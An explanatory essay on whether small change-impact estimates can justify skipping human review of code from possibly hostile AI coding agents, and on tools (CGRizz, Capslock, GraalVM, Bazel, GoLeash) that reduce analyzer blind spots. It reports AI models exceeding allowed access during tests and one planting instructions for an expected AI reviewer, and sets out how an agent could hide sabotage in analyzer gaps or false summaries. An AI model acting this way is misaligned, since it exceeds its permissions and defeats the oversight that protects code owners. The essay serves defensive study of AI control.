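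Anthropic ran the largest search. Before the AISI incident came to light, it had learned of cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The company later found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

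Four in 481 million isn't an estimate of how often AI agents write hostile code. The initial filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it could have discarded a transcript in which an agent sabotaged a program without going online. Most of the transcripts also came from situations very different from the ones that led to trouble. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs. The rate seems to depend heavily on the model and the task, which a single average hides.

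In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low rather than very low" and says the recent incidents made it less certain.

Suppose one AI-written change in a million is hostile. RADAR has reached more than 25,000 changes a day. At that volume, there would be a hostile change about every 40 days. Most companies handle far fewer changes and could go decades without one.

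The rarity of hostile changes can still be a good reason to skip a review. If a successful attack would cost a company £50 million and a reviewer would catch half of such attacks, then reviewing a change with a one-in-a-million chance of being hostile prevents £25 of expected damage, which barely justifies £20 of an engineer's time. If the chance were one in ten million, the review would prevent only £2.50 of expected damage and wouldn't be worthwhile, at least as a defence against sabotage.

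The small estimate affects this calculation only through the likelihood ratio. With Meta's ratio of 0.44, the £25 falls to £11, and the company should skip the review. With the assumed limit of 1.11, the £25 rises to about £28, and the company should keep the review. Skipping reviews because hostile changes are very rare may be sound, but that reason doesn't depend on the estimate. A company that skips them because the estimate is small needs some evidence that hostile changes tend to have large estimates.

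### An agent that doesn't know the analyzer

By assumption, the agent can't run the team's analyzer, and it may not know which one the team uses. This probably makes concealment harder. Reif's tests showed that different analyzers miss different calls, so if the agent guessed the wrong analyzer, its change could get a large estimate and a person would read it. Such mistakes would move the agent up from the last row in the table of likelihood ratios.

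But the agent may not need to know much. If a harmful change truly has a small reach, every accurate analyzer will give it a small estimate. The studies of ordinary programs also found that tools miss dependencies nobody is trying to hide, so an agent could benefit from such a gap without having planned to.

The assumption also favors the team. Meta's coding agent, RACER, automatically tries again when its changes cause errors in builds, tests or static analysis. Adams and colleagues don't suggest that RACER is given its risk score, but coding agents in ordinary use do get information from some of the tools that check their work. Over time, they could learn more about those tools than the threat model allows.

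XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight other Mythos 5 runs from the AISI exercise, and that in five of them the model expected an AI reviewer and tried to plant instructions for it. This suggests that a capable agent may plan around checks it expects but hasn't seen. It isn't evidence that the agent is good at misleading a call graph, which doesn't follow instructions.

### Other checks

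None of the companies described earlier relies on a single estimate. Besides RADAR's other filters, Meta normally releases changes in stages and watches for problems afterwards, and it can pause automatic approval for a source that causes incidents. A hostile change has to get past all of these safeguards, so a worthless estimate doesn't necessarily make the whole system weak.

Obstacles seem to stop some attacks. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back in AISI's scenarios, their reasoning mainly cited a practical barrier, such as being unable to create an account. The other models that held back mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that these first three models might attack more often if it were easier, which is worrying but also a reason to keep as many barriers as possible.

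Removing a barrier because an estimate is small can let more hostile changes through. In an invented example, 100 hostile changes all have small estimates. A language-model reviewer stops 70, and tests stop six of the remaining 30, leaving 24. If people review those 24 and catch half, 12 get through, whereas a rule that skips human review for small estimates lets through all 24. Whatever the numbers, the rule makes things worse if human reviewers would have caught even one of the changes.

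The example also assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that each check works equally well on whatever the previous ones missed. Newer versions of Meta's risk score take the author's summary as an input, so a persuasive but false explanation there could mislead both the score and another model that reads the summary along with the change.

In the AISI incident, an outsider grew suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, and the maintainer refused it. UK AISI judged that some of the attempts only just failed, and that alert people had stopped them rather than a dependable technical safeguard. One refusal doesn't show that people usually catch malicious code, and maintainers often miss mistakes, as they did when they accepted 64 faulty changes from Minnesota. But it would be odd to respond to this incident by having people read fewer changes from agents that might be hostile.

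### Code that looks unusual

Many of the calls that analyzers miss involve features such as reflection or `eval`. In some programs, a hostile change that used these features would stand out. For example, a reviewer should question a change that adds `eval` to a small calculator that has never used it. Wheeler thought that most of the contest entries that escaped the precautions would still look suspicious to a reader.

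But many web applications and business programs routinely use these features. A rule that treated every use as suspicious would flag many honest changes, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore it.

The unusual code may not be in the change, either. In the shop, the lookup by name is in the invoice plugin, which the edit to `format_price` doesn't touch, so a reviewer who looked only at the edited lines would see ordinary arithmetic.

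Finally, someone or something has to notice the odd construct. If a team reads only the changes with large estimates, no person will see an odd construct in a change with a small one. A language model might spot it, and RADAR and Vercel both have one read the code, but then the protection depends on the model's judgement of the code, and the small estimate adds nothing.

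## What would make an impact estimate harder to deceive?

A small estimate would be stronger evidence if the analyzer also reported what it had failed to analyze. At present, a list of four functions looks the same whether the tool analyzed the whole program or only half of it. Rafieian and colleagues' tool, CGRizz, addresses this by adding warnings to existing Java analyzers. Teams can also restrict what code people and agents may write, check what that code can do, or limit its effects when it runs.

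### Warnings where the analyzer gives up

CGRizz works in two phases, training and deployment. In training, it runs a collection of programs and looks for calls that happened but are missing from the analyzer's call graph. An AI agent then reads the source code of both the program and the analyzer and proposes a cause for each missing call. For the call to `hello` that OPAL missed in the earlier reflection example, the agent traced the cause to particular lines of OPAL's code.

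The agent may be wrong about why the analyzer missed a call, so CGRizz tests each explanation in three ways. It adds monitoring code to the original program, which must show that the suspected pattern led to the missed call. It writes a small program that must reproduce the problem. It also inserts a warning into the analyzer at the suspected lines, and the warning must appear when the analyzer processes the small program. In one case, the agent explained a call missed by WALA as the result of reflection, but the monitoring code did not support this. The agent then found that WALA lost track of an object when the program stored it in a lookup table and retrieved it later.

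The training programs produced 1,459 missing calls across OPAL, WALA and Soot. The agent explained 151 of them, taking about half an hour for each, and the researchers found all 151 explanations correct. CGRizz matched another 1,227 to causes it had already confirmed. In a sample of 100 matches, 86 were right. The other 14 calls were matched to the wrong cause, but CGRizz had found their actual causes elsewhere.

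In deployment, a team analyzes its own program with the modified analyzer, without running the program, and gets the warnings along with the call graph. Rafieian and colleagues estimate that the warnings would flag 74% of the missing calls in new programs for WALA, 82% for Soot and 92% for OPAL. They assumed that a warning learned from one missing call would also appear for every other call matched to the same cause. The WALA figure is especially uncertain because it varied widely with the choice of training programs.

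A direct test on eight new programs gave similar results. The warnings flagged 5 of 6 causes for WALA, 9 of 12 for Soot and 9 of 11 for OPAL. Training on real programs seems essential, because causes learned only from tiny test programs matched just 2.9% of the missing calls in real ones.

The researchers give no false-alarm rate, because a warning with no recorded missing call may still be correct if the runs didn't reach that code. Some warnings appear in places too general to be useful. The percentages leave out calls from Java's own libraries and calls that the virtual machine starts.

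All of these were ordinary programs, written by people with no reason to avoid the warnings. A hostile agent's code might contain a larger share of gaps that CGRizz has never encountered, so the 74% to 92% range can't be applied to it.

### Counting the unknown as wide-reaching

When the analyzer warns that it can't determine a change's reach, the team can treat the reach as large and have a person read the change. An author then gains nothing by writing code that triggers the warning.

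In the online shop, the analyzer would attach its warning to the invoice plugin, which an edit to `format_price` doesn't touch. If the policy counts only warnings in the edited lines, the edit still gets an estimate of four functions and passes. If it counts warnings anywhere in the program, every edit to the shop is treated as wide-reaching for as long as the plugin exists.

As a compromise, a person could record which functions the plugin can look up, as Reif did for Xalan, and the policy could flag any change that adds a new warning. The team would have to keep that record up to date, and this approach would still depend on the analyzer to detect new gaps.

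The policy's value also depends on how many harmless changes it flags. Suppose that at first every hostile change passes, along with 90% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1/0.9, or 1.11. The new policy then flags half of the hostile changes. If 70% of harmless changes still pass, the ratio falls to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and a pass becomes weak evidence of safety. If only 45% of harmless changes still pass, the ratio is 0.5/0.45, or 1.11. A person would now read half of the hostile changes, which is a benefit, but a pass would be no better evidence of safety than before.

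None of this helps with a harmful change whose reach really is small. Minimum risk levels for sensitive areas, like the ones GitLab plans, are more useful for such changes.

### Writing programs that tools can follow

A team can also remove the code that causes the warnings. Rafieian and colleagues gave a coding agent CGRizz's reports on 47 missing calls and told it to rewrite the programs without changing their behavior. In 30 cases (64%), the analyzer no longer missed the call and the rewritten program passed tests written by a second agent. One edit recovered 31 missing calls.

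Some rewrites make a program harder to maintain. In one, the original code used Java to look up every message type in a category, and OPAL couldn't determine which types the lookup would return. The agent replaced the lookup with a hard-coded list, which OPAL could follow, but anyone who adds a message type later must remember to add it to the list. If the coding agent is untrusted, somebody also has to check its rewrite.

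A team could adopt a stricter rule and limit itself to a subset of its language, with no `eval`, no loading of code at run time and no lookups by computed name. But some of the other 17 programs relied on library functions that the agent couldn't safely replace, and others behaved in ways that no static tool could determine. A team with such code would need exceptions to its rule, and the analyzer would have to treat each exception as unknown.

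GraalVM Native Image, an Oracle tool that compiles Java programs into standalone executables, enforces a restriction of this kind. Under its *closed-world assumption*, the compiler must have all the code at build time, and the program can't load more later. According to GraalVM's documentation, the compiler finds every method reachable from the program's entry point and compiles only those.

Reflection needs special treatment under this rule. If a program looks up a class by a constant name, or by a simple combination such as `"F" + "oo"`, the compiler identifies the class automatically. Otherwise, developers must declare the class in a separate file, as Oracle's *Reachability Metadata* explains. A program that looks up an undeclared class gets an error, even if the class exists. The error is likely to break the program, and somebody will probably investigate, whereas in ordinary Java the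 lookup would succeed and the gap in the call graph would go unnoticed.

A declaration names code that a program may look up, but doesn't identify which code looks it up. If the shop were a Java program built this way, an impact tool could read the declarations and mark `format_price` as having unknown callers. The tool would then count an edit as wide-reaching if the backward walk from that edit reached `format_price` or any other declared function. Small estimates for other edits would be more trustworthy, because hidden lookups could no longer add to their reach.

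The benefit depends on narrow declarations. Developers can declare all of a class's methods at once, which is convenient but brings back much of the uncertainty. They also have to work out which declarations the program needs. Oracle provides a tool that records lookups while the program runs, but it can't record a lookup that doesn't happen during those runs.

Configuration can still affect a closed program. Native Image runs some of a program's code during the build, and in one of Oracle's examples that code reads a class name from a text file. Editing that file could therefore change which class the finished program uses, even if the source code stays the same.

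The closed world is also becoming optional. InfoQ's *Java News Roundup* (2025) reported on Project Crema, Oracle's plan to let Native Image programs load new classes as they run. GraalVM (2026) release 25.1.3, from June 2026, includes an early version that a build option enables. This will make Native Image practical for more programs, but a team that relies on the closed world now has to make sure nobody turns the option on. The untrusted agent considered here can't change the analyzer's settings, but it might propose a change to the program's build options, and a person should read any such change.

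### Listing powers instead of reach

Google's Capslock, a tool for programs written in Go, instead lists the privileged operations that a package can perform, such as reading files, using the network or starting other programs. It finds these by following calls forwards from the package, through its dependencies, to functions in Go's standard library. Google's *Capslock* (2023) explains the tool by the principle of least privilege, which holds that code should have only the access it needs. A package that analyzes data, for example, normally has no reason to use the network.

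Suppose somebody edits `format_price` to fetch the latest exchange rate from a website. The same functions depend on it, so its impact estimate doesn't change, but its list of powers now includes the network. Capslock has a command that lists the powers added between two versions of a program. git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026) builds on Capslock and makes a project's automated checks fail when the code or its dependencies gain a new power. The project keeps its list of approved powers in the repository, so a team would have to stop an agent from editing that list along with the code.

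New powers are uncommon enough for people to review each one. In *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev*, McClintock and Dethridge report that fewer than 2% of package updates introduce one. The share may be even lower for individual changes, which are usually much smaller than package updates.

Capslock can't fully analyze reflection, code written in C or assembly, or pointers that bypass Go's safety rules, so it also reports their use as powers. It reports other calls that it couldn't follow under a category called "unanalyzed". Google's *Caveats* explains that reflection is listed so that users have some indication that the tool may have missed a power. This is close to the policy of counting the unknown as wide-reaching.

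A team that sent all code flagged for reflection, unsafe pointers or unanalyzed calls to a reviewer would soon be reading nearly everything, and would get a large number of reports about harmless code. Most uses of reflection do something simple, such as reading the fields of an object. For one 2023 version of gRPC, a widely used library that lets programs call one another over a network, deps.dev's *google.golang.org/grpc* shows 139 direct and 1,780 indirect entries under "unanalyzed", and similar numbers for reflection. Even Capslock's analysis of its own code lists all three.

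Reporting only additions avoids most of this noise, but it misses new uses of powers a package already has. If a package already uses reflection, using it again adds nothing to the list. The same is true of ordinary powers such as file access. The function in the earlier example already deletes old backups, so an edit that makes it delete new ones too would not appear as an addition.

Google acknowledges that having the right set of powers doesn't show that a library works correctly, and that deliberately hidden mistakes are hard to find even with careful human review. It also warns that one kind of concurrency error can cause arbitrary behaviour that Capslock doesn't report. The tool also lists powers that a program never uses, because it counts every branch of a function, whether or not that branch ever runs. The results apply to one build, so a version for another operating system may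 have different powers.

### Builds that use only declared inputs

A build-target graph can be incomplete because the build files contain wrong declarations, as with the many undeclared inputs in Make projects. An isolated build turns some of these omissions into errors. For example, Bazel can run each build step in a folder containing only the step's declared inputs, so a step that expects another file there usually fails.

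VirtusLab's *Hermeticity & Sandboxing* gives a harmless example, in which a build step reads `config/input.txt` but doesn't declare it. An ordinary build finds the file and succeeds, but an isolated build stops with a message that the file doesn't exist, so the developer has to declare it. The build graph then includes the dependency, and the impact estimate for an edit to the file includes everything that relies on it.

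Bazel's documentation reports that isolation rarely slows builds on Linux by more than a few percent. But isolation is better at catching accidents than at containing a hostile build step. A process in Bazel's sandbox can still read other files on the computer, and blocking its network access is optional. On some systems, Bazel switches to weaker isolation without an error unless the team has configured it not to. Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022) notes that Nix, another build system, is stricter by design.

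Bazel's *Hermeticity* also describes the goal that the same source and settings should always produce the same output. A team can check this by building a program twice, preferably on different computers, and comparing fingerprints of the results. A difference means something besides the declared inputs affected the build. Often the cause is only a timestamp or a build number, and developers have to remove these harmless differences before the comparison is useful.

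A *reproducible build* helps an impact estimate mainly by letting other people confirm which source produced a release. In the XZ attack, comparing a build from the repository with one from the release archive could have exposed the effect of the extra script. Reproducibility doesn't make the source safer, because every faithful build will include any hostile change in the repository.

### Watching and limiting the running program

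*Tracing* records what a program does as it runs, so it can catch calls that static analysis fails to predict. A trace of the shop printing an invoice would include the call from the plugin to `format_price`, which a team could then add to its graph. Adding traced calls can also involve less overhead than a purely static solution, as it did for one method of reflection-aware test selection.

However, a trace contains only the code that ran. Some Obfuscated V Contest programs were written to miscount votes on election day, 2 November, and a trace made the day before could have missed the instructions that did it. A trace can prove that a dependency exists, but a call's absence from the trace is weak evidence that the call can't happen, especially if a hostile author chose when it would happen.

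A run-time limit blocks or reports a forbidden action when the program attempts it, whatever the impact estimate was. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) applies separate limits to each package in a Go program. It monitors the program during trusted runs and records which packages read files, open connections and so on. Later it checks each request the program makes to the operating system, identifies the package responsible, and reports the request or stops the program if that package hasn't made such requests before.

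The researchers inserted five kinds of simulated attack into the packages of five real programs, one package at a time. GoLeash detected an average of 98% of the attacks, compared with 32% for a single set of limits on the whole program. The whole-program limits missed more because a large program usually has a legitimate need for the network, so they have to allow network use even by the packages that don't need it. GoLeash increased the processor time for each request by 1.3% to 5.1%.

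Cesarano and colleagues also compared GoLeash with Capslock. The table adds up their results across the five programs for one kind of attack, which sent system information to another computer.

| Packages | Attacks | Capslock detected | GoLeash detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Capslock's graph, and ran | 288 | 176 | 284 |
| Missing from Capslock's graph, but ran | 365 | None | 364 |
| In Capslock's graph, but never ran | 1,056 | 725 | None |

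GoLeash was much better on code that ran, partly because Capslock uses broader categories that don't, for example, distinguish between reading and writing a file. More than half of the packages that ran were missing from Capslock's graph, which the researchers attribute mainly to reflection and plugins. But only Capslock could examine the code that never ran, so the two tools are more useful together than alone.

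GoLeash achieved its high detection rate against simulated attacks that imitated known ones and weren't adapted to evade it. A package that already has broad permissions could misuse them without triggering an alarm. GoLeash also doesn't cover build scripts, or mistakes in logic that require no new access. The researchers saw no false alarms, but they tested on the same activity GoLeash had learned from, so the result doesn't show how many a real team would get.

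GoLeash was designed to defend against attacks through other people's packages, so a team would have to use it differently with its own coding agent. If the team rebuilt the list of permitted actions from a run that included the agent's change, the new list could include a harmful action. The team would need to test the change against the old list and have a person approve any additions.

*NodeShield* (2025) presents a similar system that enforces the dependency graph of JavaScript programs running on Node.js. It checks every attempt to import code against a list of the program's packages and their declared dependencies, and it can block a package from loading another that it hasn't declared. A dependency missing from the graph would otherwise be a possible error in the impact estimate, but under NodeShield the program can't use that dependency. The protection applies to whole packages, though,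 so it wouldn't reveal a missing call between two functions in the same package.

Simpler sandboxes put one set of limits on an entire process. Capsicum, for instance, has a mode in which a process can use only rights explicitly delegated to it, according to *Capsicum(4) lightweight OS capability and sandbox framework*. This works well for code with a narrow job, such as a program that resizes photos. If the program could read only one picture and write only one file, its author could do little damage elsewhere as long as the sandbox held.

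Oracle already offers a product that relies on this kind of protection instead of code review. *GraalVM 25.2 is here!* (Yurenko, 2026) announced an AI agent that turns written requests into plugins, which run in a sandbox. That may be reasonable for a small plugin with few permissions, but it is less suitable for code central to a business. The shop's payment code has to be able to charge customers, so a sandbox that permits this can't detect an edit that makes the code charge them the wrong amount.
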